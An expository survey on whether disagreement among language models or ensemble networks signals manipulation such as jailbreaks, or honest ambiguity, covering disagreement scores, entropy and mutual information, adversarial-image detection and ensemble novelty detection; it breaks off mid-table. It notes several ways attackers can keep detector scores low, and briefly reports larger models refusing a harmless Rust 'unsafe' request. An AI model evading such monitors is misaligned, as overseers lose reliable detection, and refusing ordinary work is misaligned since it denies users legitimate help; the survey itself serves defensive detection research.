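# When disagreement between AI models signals manipulation and when it signals an open question

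## What counts as disagreement between model viewpoints?

Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce wrong, harmful or dishonest answers in fluent prose. Researchers therefore look for warning signs they can spot without knowing the right answer, such as disagreement. An operator gives the same input to several sources, compares their answers, and treats disagreement as a reason to look closer. Each source is a *viewpoint*, and the set being compared is an *ensemble*.

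Machine-learning researchers have used disagreement between models since at least 1992, when query by committee was introduced. This method trains several models and has a human label the examples on which they disagree most. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) relates its own measure of disagreement between chatbots to query by committee. Some newer methods go further and treat disagreement as evidence that someone is attacking the model or that the model is lying.

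Suppose an operator sends three prompts to a panel of four models. The first is a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to make a model give content that its developer trained it to refuse. This one disguises a request for dangerous instructions as something harmless. Two models refuse and two comply. The second prompt is "Which man won the US Open in 2010?" Two models answer Rafael Nadal, who won the tennis tournament, and two answer Graeme McDowell, who won the golf tournament.

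The third prompt comes from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their conduct. The narrator's girlfriend, who gets anxious after caffeine, asks for a cup of Earl Grey, and the narrator tries to talk her out of it. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models whether the narrator was in the wrong. Three answered that no one was at fault, and one blamed the girlfriend.

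Only the first prompt involves *manipulation*, a deliberate attempt by a user, a document's author or a model to produce an answer that would not otherwise be given or believed. The US Open question is an *ambiguous question* because its wording has several readings, each with its own answer. The tea dilemma is a *contested question* because it has only one reading, but informed people still disagree about the answer. Both are cases of *honest ambiguity*, and an operator who saw only the votes could not distinguish them from the attack.

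### Where viewpoints come from

There are six common ways to get more than one viewpoint. They differ in what they vary and what they leave alone. ("Weights" are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.)

| Viewpoints | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Weights, and usually training data and developer | The prompt |
| Repeated samples from one model | The random choice of words | The model and the prompt |
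| Altered copies of the prompt | Wording, small details, narrator | The model and the intended meaning |
| Personas (roles given by instruction or training) | The role | The question, and most or all of the weights |
| Debaters | The side each one argues, and what it has read from the others | The question, and often the model |
| One model under different conditions | Instructions, order of tasks, earlier conversation | The model and the matter at issue |

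The right-hand column matters most, because an error in the fixed part will appear in every viewpoint. If a model's weights encode a false date, twenty samples will probably all repeat it. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) addresses this failure with a method that compares a model's answers with those of models from other developers. The paper warns that an ensemble of similar models will understate the uncertainty.

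Viewpoints can also be more or less separate. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each of 150 small models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, then correlated those rates between models. Two models that shared pretraining (the long first phase of training, on general text) and differed only in the random order of their later safety training correlated at 0.984. For practical purposes they were one viewpoint, and two products built on one pretrained model may likewise hardly differ. Repeating pretraining on the same data with a different random seed lowered the correlation to 0.811, so models can be usefully different even when they share all their data. Changing the data as well lowered the correlation only to 0.779, which is still high enough that models with different training data mostly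 failed to refuse the same prompts.

Debaters raise a different problem because they read one another's answers. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) compared separate calls to a model with a group discussion in which five personas answered independently in the first round and saw the whole conversation in the next two. Answers given after the first round of such a discussion are no longer independent votes. If the organiser assigns opposite sides, the debaters disagree by design, so their disagreement alone carries no information.

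### Putting a number on a split

A *disagreement score* measures how much the viewpoints' answers differ. The simplest scores count votes. In the tea dilemma, three of the four models agree, so the majority share is 0.75 and the disagreement is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Another option is to calculate the fraction of pairs that disagree. Four models make six pairs, and the lone dissenter differs from the others in three of them, which gives 0.5. Both scores are valid, so comparing scores across studies requires checking which formula each study used.

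*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) uses the majority share, the fraction of responses with the most common label, for repeated samples from one model. Larsen ran each of 876 harmful requests through the same model twenty times and had a second model label every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. One request for copyrighted material got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliant responses, so its majority share was 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen counts a prompt as unstable if its majority share is below 0.8.

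A judge must label the responses before they can be counted as votes, and some apparent disagreement between viewpoints comes from the judge's labeling. For one of Larsen's models, replacing the judge lowered the share of prompts with at least one dissenting label from 32% to 27.3%, even though the responses were the same.

Free text is hard to sort into labels, so many methods use *average pairwise distance* instead. A separate program turns each answer into a list of numbers (an embedding), with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The distance between two answers is one minus the similarity of their lists. If three models answer a question and the distances are 0.1 between the first and second, 0.8 between the first and third, and 0.9 between the second and third, the score is (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.6. With votes, where the distance is 0 for the same label and 1 for different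 ones, this becomes the pair count from the tea example.

Hamidieh and colleagues take the average distance between one model's answers and the other models' answers, then subtract the average distance among the first model's own repeated answers. If a model's answers are 0.05 apart on average and 0.60 from the other models' answers, the gap is 0.55. A large gap identifies a model that answers consistently but differently from the others, which would look safe if we only sampled that model repeatedly.

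When answers lie on a scale, their standard deviation is an adequate measure of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues graded responses from 0 to 6 by how strongly each favoured a given value, such as business optimisation, and counted a standard deviation of 1.5 or more across models as high disagreement. The models' grades must span at least three points to reach that threshold, and a three-point span is enough only if half the models are at each end. Entropy and mutual information are finer measures that use the full probability distribution over answers.

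### Why viewpoints split

Manipulation is one cause of disagreement between models. A jailbreak may get past one model's training and fail against another's. A cue in the text can also shift a verdict. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added short persuasive lines to 2,939 dilemmas, such as a claim that everyone the narrator had asked was on the narrator's side, 10.8% of verdicts changed. The effect is smaller than this suggests, because the same models contradicted themselves on about 8% of dilemmas when nothing had changed. Some of the added lines may also not count as manipulation, since other people's opinions can be real evidence about a quarrel.

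When the researchers replaced the narrator's closing question in the tea dilemma with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming the narrator. The edit changed the majority's verdict, but at least three of the four models still agreed with one another, so a score based on how the models' votes split would not have risen.

The input may instead be *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike those the models were trained on. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of niche technical material and events that happened after training ended. Models have little relevant training data for such inputs, so each may guess differently.

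Lack of knowledge can also split a panel on ordinary questions. Two models may each consistently repeat a different wrong answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a way to catch such errors by measuring how low a probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer. The measurement also flags hard or ambiguous examples, which helps with curating training data but makes errors harder to isolate.

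Improving the models will not remove disagreement caused by ambiguous wording. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "What is the capital of this country?", which even a perfect model could not answer without more context. A clearly worded task may also have many good answers. Hamidieh and colleagues found that their score worked worst on summarising news articles, where two very different summaries can both be fine.

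Models differ on contested questions partly because their developers trained them to weigh considerations differently. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports, from a small sample, that models from different providers rely on systematically different moral considerations. Zhang and colleagues gave twelve models more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between two legitimate values, and found substantial divergence across most of the models in over 70,000 of them. They traced many of the disagreements they examined to principles in OpenAI's published rules for its models that conflict or allow several interpretations. The researchers built these scenarios to be hard, so the proportion is a poor guide to how often models disagree in everyday use, but it does show that models can disagree on many questions without anyone manipulating them.

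The remaining source of disagreement is noise. In Larsen's experiment, 18–28% of the harmful requests, depending on the model, got more than one label across the twenty runs. Even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from word choice, 5–12% did, because of tiny differences in hardware arithmetic and inconsistency in the judge. Labels varied most where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear. They were unstable for 89% of the copyright requests, compared with none of the self-harm requests.

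Assigning a model a role also adds noise. Yao found that a single sentence such as "You are an elementary school teacher" produced most of the extra spread of opinion that personas produced, while raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 had almost no effect. Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, tested 41 personas on multiple-choice questions under 48 combinations of prompt format and temperature. For the largest of their models, a persona's accuracy differed by only 1.6 percentage points, on average, between two settings. But of the questions a persona answered correctly in at least one setting, it missed more than half in another. A disagreement detector compares individual answers, so it can pick up this noise even when overall accuracy is stable.

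Personas are a poor stand-in for the range of human opinion. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) found that thirty persona descriptions failed to produce the variation that people show when judging how likely something is.

The way an operator asks a question can change a model's answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that trivial edits to a dilemma changed 7.5% of verdicts, about the level of noise, while retelling it from another point of view changed 24.3%. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%, and giving the model only the story, without instructions, changed 55%. An operator who compares one model's answers under different conditions should expect many disagreements that come from the conditions.

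These causes can also occur together. For example, a jailbreak can be an unfamiliar input, and a contested question can be badly worded. Users struggle to tell whether uncertainty comes from the question, missing knowledge or random sampling, which Liu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

### From a score to an alarm

A detector flags every input whose disagreement score passes some threshold. Four figures help us judge its performance. The *false-positive rate* is the share of unmanipulated inputs that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged inputs that are manipulated. The *base rate* is the share of all inputs that are manipulated. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random manipulated input scores higher than a random unmanipulated one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

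In a hypothetical set of ten prompts, two are jailbreaks, so the base rate is 20%. The jailbreaks score 0.6 and 0.3. Among the eight innocent prompts, the US Open question scores 0.5 and the other seven score 0.1. With a threshold of 0.4, the detector flags one jailbreak and the US Open question, so it misses half the jailbreaks and its precision is 50%. The false-positive rate is one in eight, or 12.5%. The AUROC is still excellent, at about 0.94, because the jailbreak scores higher in fifteen of the sixteen possible pairings of a jailbreak with an innocent prompt.

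A study's definition of a positive case also matters. Hamidieh and colleagues count wrong answers as positive, and report that adding other models' answers raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on short factual questions. This result supports using disagreement to find errors, but it doesn't show that disagreement finds attackers.

A harmless request can produce the same mix of refusal and compliance as a jailbreak that some models resist. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for code in Rust, a programming language in which "unsafe" is the name of an ordinary feature. Some larger models refused, while smaller models from the same families complied. A detector that looks for refusals alongside compliance would mistake this request for a jailbreak.

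When models split, an operator needs to know how likely manipulation is. A researcher who collects jailbreaks and counts how many of them divide a panel has measured the reverse, which is how likely a split is given manipulation. To calculate the first probability from the second, the operator also needs the base rate of manipulation and the false-positive rate, which could be very high on some kinds of question. For example, two models gave different verdicts on about 29% of the Reddit dilemmas when nothing had been added to sway the verdict. GPT-4.1, asked three times, repeated its own verdict on 96% of those dilemmas.

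## Can the form of the disagreement separate ambiguity from anomaly?

A vote count doesn't show how confident each model was. Two models may split one against one by chance, when each gives both answers about equal probability, or because each is confident in a different answer. An operator who can see the probability each model gives to each answer can tell these cases apart. Researchers who study image classifiers have used this difference to separate ambiguous inputs from anomalies, which are inputs unlike anything in the models' training data. The method works fairly well on handwritten digits, but several of its assumptions fail for chatbots and contested questions.

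### Dividing uncertainty into two parts

*Entropy* measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For probabilities p(y) over the possible answers y, it is

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

and its unit is the bit. A 50/50 forecast has an entropy of 1 bit, a 99/1 forecast has about 0.08 bits, and complete certainty has 0.

Suppose N viewpoints give the forecasts p₁ to p_N, and let q be their average. *Predictive entropy* is the entropy of that average, H(q). Since q is the average of the pᵢ, we can write it as

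H(q) = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σ_y pᵢ(y) log₂ q(y)

The viewpoints' average individual entropy is the same expression with pᵢ(y) inside the logarithm instead of q(y). Subtracting it from the predictive entropy leaves

(1/N) Σᵢ Σ_y pᵢ(y) log₂ [pᵢ(y) / q(y)]

which is the average distance (strictly, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) of each viewpoint from the average forecast. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all the viewpoints give identical forecasts. This remainder is the *mutual information*, so

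predictive entropy = average individual entropy + mutual information

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) gives an interpretation that makes the name "mutual information" easier to understand. If you pick a viewpoint at random and draw an answer from its forecast, the mutual information is the average number of bits the answer reveals about which viewpoint it came from.

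Three cases with two viewpoints and two possible answers show how the parts behave.

| Case | Forecasts | Predictive entropy | Average individual entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared doubt | 50/50 and 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Opposed certainty | 99/1 and 1/99 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Shared mistake | 99/1 and 99/1, favouring a wrong answer | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Predictive entropy is 1 bit both when every model is split evenly between two answers and when half the models are certain of one answer and half are certain of the other, so it can't distinguish these cases. Mutual information can, because it is 0 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second. Neither measure is high when the models all confidently make the same mistake, so no score of this kind will catch it.

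Researchers usually take the average individual entropy to measure *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from the input and remains however much a model learns. For example, the best possible forecast of a fair coin is still 50/50. They take mutual information to measure *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the models' lack of knowledge. A model that never learned arithmetic is uncertain about 2 + 3, although the question has a definite answer.

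*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains why this reading is plausible. Training pushes every network in an ensemble towards the true probabilities. If all the networks reach those probabilities, they agree exactly, and any remaining entropy comes from the question itself. If they have too little data to do so, their different random starting points lead them to different guesses. The argument therefore depends on the networks being trained towards the same target and making different errors.

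### The digit between 1 and 7

A 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, credits Depeweg and colleagues with formalising this decomposition and Smith and Gal with popularising it. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) examines a form of manipulation called an *adversarial image*, a picture with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier confidently wrong. Smith and Gal suspected that such images lie far from the training data, where nothing constrains the network's predictions. If so, high epistemic uncertainty should reveal them.

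Predictive entropy would be a poor way to detect tampering because it would also flag ambiguous inputs that nobody has tampered with. For a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7, predictive entropy is high because both answers fit, but mutual information is low because the networks agree that both fit.

Smith and Gal tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They got different viewpoints from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times and switches off a random set of its units each time. They then blended pairs of different digits in two ways. The first mixed the pixels, giving something like a double exposure that resembles no real digit. The second used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and rebuilds them. Mixing two codes gives a believable in-between digit. Entropy rose in the middle of both kinds of blend, but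 mutual information peaked only for the double exposures and stayed roughly flat for the believable digits. The midpoints of 3,000 blends showed the same contrast.

They also found that the method failed in some regions, where the autoencoder produced nonsense but the network was confident and mutual information was low. The network classified one meaningless scribble as a 2 with high confidence. Combining several dropout networks with different random starting points fixed some of these failures, which suggests that repeated runs of one network are too similar to reveal all of its uncertainty.

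The next experiment used real attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. The detector had to separate attacked photographs from ordinary ones and ones with random noise added, using twenty runs of the network per image. Mutual information detected the attacks better than predictive entropy did, but its performance was mediocre. Against the basic iterative method, which changes an image in many small steps, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.73 and predictive entropy had 0.07. Against the fast gradient method, which takes one large step, the figures were 0.56 and 0.43, both close to chance.

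An AUROC of 0.07 means that the network was nearly always more certain about attacked photographs than about unattacked ones. An alarm that flagged unusually low entropy instead would have scored 0.93 on the same images, easily beating mutual information. But an attacker who knows about this reversed alarm can stop altering the photograph as soon as the network is about as confident as it normally is.

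Some earlier detectors used the variance of the predicted probabilities across runs, without much theory to justify it. Smith and Gal showed that, up to a constant factor, this variance is the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information. With opposed certainty, the variance of each answer's probability is 0.49², or about 0.24, and in the other two cases it is zero, so variance identifies the same case as mutual information. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) instead expands around the average forecast, which divides each answer's variance by its average probability. This gives more weight to disagreement over answers with a low average probability.

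The paper also warns that attacks can keep mutual information low. Attack algorithms raise the probability of a wrong answer, which tends to lower predictive entropy as a side effect. Mutual information is one part of that entropy, so it can never be larger. Once an attack has pushed the average forecast to 99/1, mutual information can't exceed 0.08 bits, however the individual viewpoints differ.

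### Deliberately ambiguous digits

According to *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021), so many researchers still used entropy alarms despite this flaw because standard image collections contain few ambiguous pictures. When aleatoric uncertainty is low everywhere, high predictive entropy can only mean epistemic uncertainty, so the simpler measure is enough. The flaw appears only when the normal inputs include ambiguous ones.

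They first show this with five small networks trained on points along a line, each labelled 0 or 1. Both labels occur around −4 and 4, so those points are ambiguous. There are no training points between −2 and 2. The ensemble's predictive entropy is high both at the ambiguous points and in this gap, but its mutual information is high only in the gap. A single network can't replace the ensemble here, because its entropy in the gap may be anywhere from low to high.

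For a more realistic test, they built Ambiguous-MNIST by blending the encodings of two digits and giving each resulting image several labels. They mixed it in equal parts with ordinary MNIST to make Dirty-MNIST, trained single networks of three designs on the mixture, and tested how well each method could distinguish its digits from the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST. Entropy had an AUROC of only 0.83 to 0.84, because ambiguous digits and clothes produced similar values. Their own method, which measures how close an image's internal representation is to those of the training images, had 0.999. It doesn't need a second model, but it does need a network designed to keep unfamiliar images apart from familiar ones.

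Unlike that comparison, another one included mutual information. The researchers started with 20 labelled digits and let each method choose more for the network to learn from, five at a time, from a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. A single network that chose by entropy picked ambiguous digits, and its accuracy peaked at about 50%. The new method reached 70% with 240 labels. An ensemble of three networks that chose by mutual information also avoided the ambiguous digits, and it clearly outperformed the same kind of ensemble choosing by predictive entropy.

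This is good evidence for the usual reading, but the low mutual information of the Ambiguous-MNIST images is partly a result of how the researchers chose them. To remove junk images, they discarded blends on which an ensemble had high mutual information. They trained new networks for the experiments instead of reusing the ones that did the filtering, which makes the test less circular, but naturally ambiguous digits would be more convincing.

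### A mixed result on adversarial images

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, retested the original application with stronger ensembles. They trained ten separate networks for each of several image collections and attacked one network at a time. They kept only images that that network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

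The best measure depended on the attack. Against a one-step attack (the fast gradient sign method), predictive entropy and average individual entropy worked best, and epistemic measures such as mutual information did worse. Against projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps, the epistemic measures worked best. The attacked network's own entropy did worse than random against this second attack, because the attack had made that network very sure of its wrong answer.

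A plausible explanation is that the crude attack leaves many networks unsure, which is shared doubt, while the careful one makes its target confident without convincing the other nine, which is closer to opposed certainty. If so, the form of the disagreement depends as much on the attacker's method as on whether there was an attack. An operator can't choose the right measure without guessing which method the attacker used.

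The experiment also favored the defender, since the attacker targeted only one network in ten. Schweighofer and colleagues expected attacks on the averaged ensemble to give similar results, because adversarial images often fool several similar networks, but they did not test this. If an attack did make the whole average confident, Smith and Gal's cap would keep mutual information low. The researchers also tried the reversed alarm, which worked well against projected gradient descent, but they warn that an attacker could easily defeat it by limiting how far confidence changes.

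### When every viewpoint is committed

The digit that could be a 1 or a 7 is a favourable example because each network's own forecast shows the ambiguity, whereas a chatbot's often does not. A model that interprets the US Open question as being about tennis may put almost no probability on the golfer.

If every viewpoint is certain, the average individual entropy is zero, so mutual information equals predictive entropy, which is then the entropy of the vote. A panel split two to two has 1 bit of mutual information, whether the input is a jailbreak or the US Open question. The three-to-one split on the tea dilemma has 0.81 bits. An operator who has only one answer from each model gains nothing from the decomposition, because they have no individual uncertainty to subtract.

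Asking each model many times helps, since the frequencies of its answers approximate its forecast. Larsen's copyright request, whose twenty responses split 2, 11 and 7, has an individual entropy of about 1.34 bits. A panel of models that all behaved this way would often split if each voted once. Repeated sampling would show that the models give each answer at similar rates, with mutual information near zero, and the operator could attribute the split to noise within each model.

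Mutual information doesn't help with contested questions. On the Reddit dilemmas, GPT-4.1 nearly always repeated its own verdict, yet different models often disagreed. When each model is consistent but the models disagree with one another, they match the opposed-certainty case and get a high mutual information score. A high score is usually taken to mean that the models lack knowledge and that more data would bring them to agree, but two models can have all the facts of a quarrel and still weigh honesty against kindness differently. Someone who believes that moral questions have right answers could still call this ignorance, but no attacker would have caused it, and a mutual information alarm would flag it just as it flags a jailbreak that splits the panel.

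### When the viewpoints share their ignorance

Shared doubt is less reassuring than the usual reading implies, because models can all answer 50/50 when they merely lack the relevant data. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a simple construction. Someone tosses a coin once and hides the result. Every training example comes from region A, where labels are random and independent of the coin. In region B, every label equals the result of the toss. A network should predict 50/50 for region B however many examples from region A it trains on, but a single labeled example from region B would reveal every label there.

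The uncertainty here is entirely a lack of knowledge, but an ensemble of well-trained networks would agree on 50/50 and have zero mutual information, which would make the question look inherently random. Young proves that, under one kind of training, ensemble disagreement shrinks to zero while the lack of knowledge stays the same. Under another kind, which fits a fixed set of data exactly, the disagreement depends on the scale an engineer chooses for the networks' random starting weights. The disagreement doesn't measure the lack of knowledge in either case.

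A 2023 critique by Wimmer and colleagues, as summarised in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), objects that mutual information is not at its maximum under complete ignorance. The 2026 paper also cites work from 2025 in which estimates of epistemic uncertainty became nearly random once the data contained real ambiguity. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) points out that the average entropy of an ensemble's individual members includes any ignorance they all share, which comparing the members can't reveal.

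Model size affects the score too. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared pairs and groups of language models of many sizes and found that disagreement shrinks as a power of the parameter count, with exponents of about 0.08 to 0.20. By that rule, models ten times larger disagree 17% to 37% less. Errors that comparing models can't reveal shrink faster, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of larger models' errors. That is encouraging for ensembles, but an alarm threshold tuned on small models would be too high for large ones.

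Christensen and colleagues found that part of the decline in mutual information follows from arithmetic. If one viewpoint is certain of an answer and the other gives the same answer a 99% probability, predictive entropy is about 0.045 bits and mutual information is 0.005 bits. Their proof for two answers implies that this is the most mutual information any pair of viewpoints with that predictive entropy can have. Confident models thus tend to have mutual information well below their individual entropy, whatever the input. In their experiments on image classifiers, mutual information fell to about 20% of predictive entropy for the largest networks, and adding more networks to the ensemble raised that share.

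### Why personas don't fit the usual reading

The formula works on any set of forecasts, but the meaning of its two parts depends on what was varied to produce the forecasts. When the models vary, mutual information estimates their ignorance and the average individual entropy measures ambiguity. Hou and colleagues instead keep one model and vary the question, adding clarifications such as "this country refers to the US" to "Who is the president of this country?" Mutual information then measures ambiguity, because it shows how much the answer depends on the clarification, and the average individual entropy estimates the model's ignorance.

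The usual reading of mutual information assumes that the viewpoints are samples from a distribution over trained weights, meaning the different networks that the same training data could have produced, but personas are not such samples. If an operator tells one persona to argue like a prosecutor and another to argue like a defence lawyer, the first may put the probability of a defendant's guilt at 99% and the second at 1%. The mutual information is then 0.92 bits, but it measures the effect of the instructions. It would be just as high if the underlying model had conclusive information about who committed the crime.

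Personas can also differ too little. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) tried to identify which of five personas had produced a model's answers and succeeded 32% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The choice of underlying model affected the answers much more than the persona did. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that models that branched off late from a shared training run disagreed much less than models trained separately from the start. They did not test personas, but personas made by instruction share all their training, so there is even less reason to expect their disagreements to reveal gaps in what the model learned.

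Average individual entropy is also a poor sign of ambiguity when the viewpoints come from changing other parts of the prompt. When Hou and colleagues created viewpoints by giving ChatGPT different worked examples, this measure barely distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones.

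## Does ensemble disagreement detect unfamiliar inputs?

Many different rules can fit the same training data. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) built a set of handwritten digits in which each digit has its own colour, so every 1 is pink and every 5 is orange. One network could sort these digits by colour and another by shape, and both would get every training image right. They would disagree only about a new kind of image, such as an orange 1. If separately trained networks do differ in this way, their disagreement is a sign that the training data did not determine the answer.

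### Deep ensembles

The standard way to get such networks is a *deep ensemble*. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends training five networks on the full data set and averaging their predictions. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the examples. Giving each network a random resample of the data, as older ensemble methods do, made the results worse, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

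In one test, networks were trained on digits and then shown letters. The ensemble's predictive entropy was low on digits and high on letters, and the entropy on letters rose with the number of networks. The networks agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1, so an unfamiliar input can cause little disagreement. The test also doesn't show whether disagreement caused the high entropy on the other letters, because predictive entropy combines disagreement with each network's own uncertainty.

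Networks that start from different random weights may still learn the same rule. When Pagliardini and colleagues trained networks on the coloured digits in the usual way and tested them on digits with random colours, accuracy was 12.3%, little better than the 10% expected from guessing. The networks had learned colour, the simplest feature, and ignored shape. An ensemble of them would unanimously call an orange 1 a 5. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports a similar failure in networks for graph data (items and the links between them). Independently trained networks learned nearly the same function and still agreed when the data shifted and their errors grew.

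### Training networks to disagree on new inputs

Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022) train networks to disagree in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*. They imagine a hospital whose software diagnoses X-rays. At the end of each week, the hospital has a batch of unlabelled X-rays, mostly of known diseases, and wants to know whether any show a new disease.

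They treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that an image is familiar, meaning that it comes from the same distribution as the training data. The detector rejects this hypothesis when a disagreement score passes a threshold. For two forecasts p and q, the disagreement is their total variation distance,

ρ(p, q) = ½ Σ_y |p(y) − q(y)|

which is 0 for identical forecasts and 1 for forecasts with no overlap. The score is the average distance over all pairs of networks. Suppose there are three possible diagnoses, and each of three networks gives 90% to a different one and 5% to each of the others. Every pair is then ½(0.85 + 0.85) = 0.85 apart, so the score is 0.85.

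To create the disagreement, the researchers make several copies, usually three, of a network that already diagnoses known diseases well. They assign each copy a different known label, such as "pneumonia", "tuberculosis" or "healthy". Each copy then trains on the correctly labelled images and the unlabelled batch, with every image in the batch given that copy's label regardless of what the image shows.

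If the batch contains X-rays of a new disease, the first copy learns to call them pneumonia, the second tuberculosis and the third healthy. No correctly labelled image contradicts these answers, so the copies learn them quickly. An ordinary tuberculosis X-ray in the same batch is also labelled "pneumonia" in the first copy's training data, but many similar images have the correct label. Networks usually learn such contradicted labels late in training, so the researchers stop early, when accuracy on a separate set of familiar images is highest. They prove that a good stopping time exists for a two-layer network and data that fall into separate clusters of similar size.

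How much the copies disagree depends on when training stops. If it stops too soon, the copies still give nearly the same answers to everything, and the detector misses the new disease. If it continues too long, they memorise the made-up labels on familiar images too. The first copy then labels an ordinary case of tuberculosis as pneumonia, the third labels it as healthy, and the detector raises false alarms about a known disease.

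The method worked better than a plain deep ensemble when the new images resembled the familiar ones. In one test, half of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, counted as familiar and the other half as new. Three networks trained with the method had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for a plain ensemble of five. At a threshold that caught 95% of the new images, the method wrongly flagged 43% of the familiar ones, compared with 61% for the plain ensemble. On a benchmark of medical images, the method's average AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best earlier method.

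A false-positive rate of 43% would still be a heavy burden for a hospital. The method also needs a batch with at least a few examples of the new class, so it can't run in real time and works better for outbreaks than for isolated cases. It would be poorly suited to detecting a new jailbreak that an attacker sends only once.

### Choosing where to disagree

Pagliardini and colleagues train their networks one after another. The first learns in the usual way. The second has to fit the same training data while disagreeing with the first on a pool of unlabelled, unfamiliar inputs. Its objective is to minimise

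loss on the training data + α × agreement on the pool

where α sets the strength of the second term. For two classes, the agreement on an input is

−log [p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)]

The expression in brackets is the chance that the two networks give different answers if each samples its answer from its own forecast. If both put 90% on the same class, that chance is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71 (using natural logarithms). If they put 90% on opposite classes, the chance rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20.

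A second network that also relied on colour would incur a high penalty on digits with unusual colours, so it has to use shape. The better network of each pair reached 90.2% accuracy on the randomly coloured digits. The researchers also trained ensembles on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on photographs from a different collection. Plain ensembles often assigned more than 90% probability to an answer, while most of the new ensembles' probabilities were below 70%. Accuracy on familiar images fell only from 92% to 91.2%.

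This objective treats the whole pool as unfamiliar, whereas Țifrea and colleagues expect a mixture and use early stopping to limit disagreement on the familiar images. If the pool's images are easy to tell apart from the training data, the second network can learn to answer differently whenever it detects one, without learning a new feature.

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, adapted the objective to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Instead of using a separate pool, they trained their networks to disagree on difficult training images, with more weight on images where the ensemble's loss is high. To save computation, they compared one random pair of networks at a time and trained only the last two layers of a shared pretrained model. Their disagreement score is the sum,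 over all classes, of the highest probability that any network gives to each class, which is a smoother version of counting the different answers.

With five networks, this score separated ImageNet photographs from the plants and animals in iNaturalist with an AUROC of 0.977. The same score on a plain ensemble reached only 0.592, but that ensemble also shared all but its last two layers, which left little room for disagreement. A single network's highest class probability is a better baseline, and it reached 0.958. The gain from five networks and a special objective was therefore small, and it may be overstated because the researchers reported the settings that detected best on the test collections.

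They also showed that too much diversity can ruin an ensemble's accuracy. In the ensemble that was best at detecting blurred and otherwise corrupted images, the five networks gave five different answers on practically every image, including ordinary ones, so an alarm based on a simple vote split would have flagged practically all of them. The ensemble's score still ranked corrupted images somewhat higher than ordinary ones, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 1%.

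### Why ensembles detect better

Plain deep ensembles detect unfamiliar images better than single networks, but Xia and Bouganis (2022) found in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that disagreement among the members does not explain this advantage for large photographs. They trained five networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine collections of unfamiliar images. The table gives false-positive rates at the threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar images.

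| Score | iNaturalist | Average of nine collections |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 59% | 62% |
| Mutual information between the five | 90% | 79% |
| Average entropy of the five | 52% | 57% |
| Average energy of the five | 40% | 43% |

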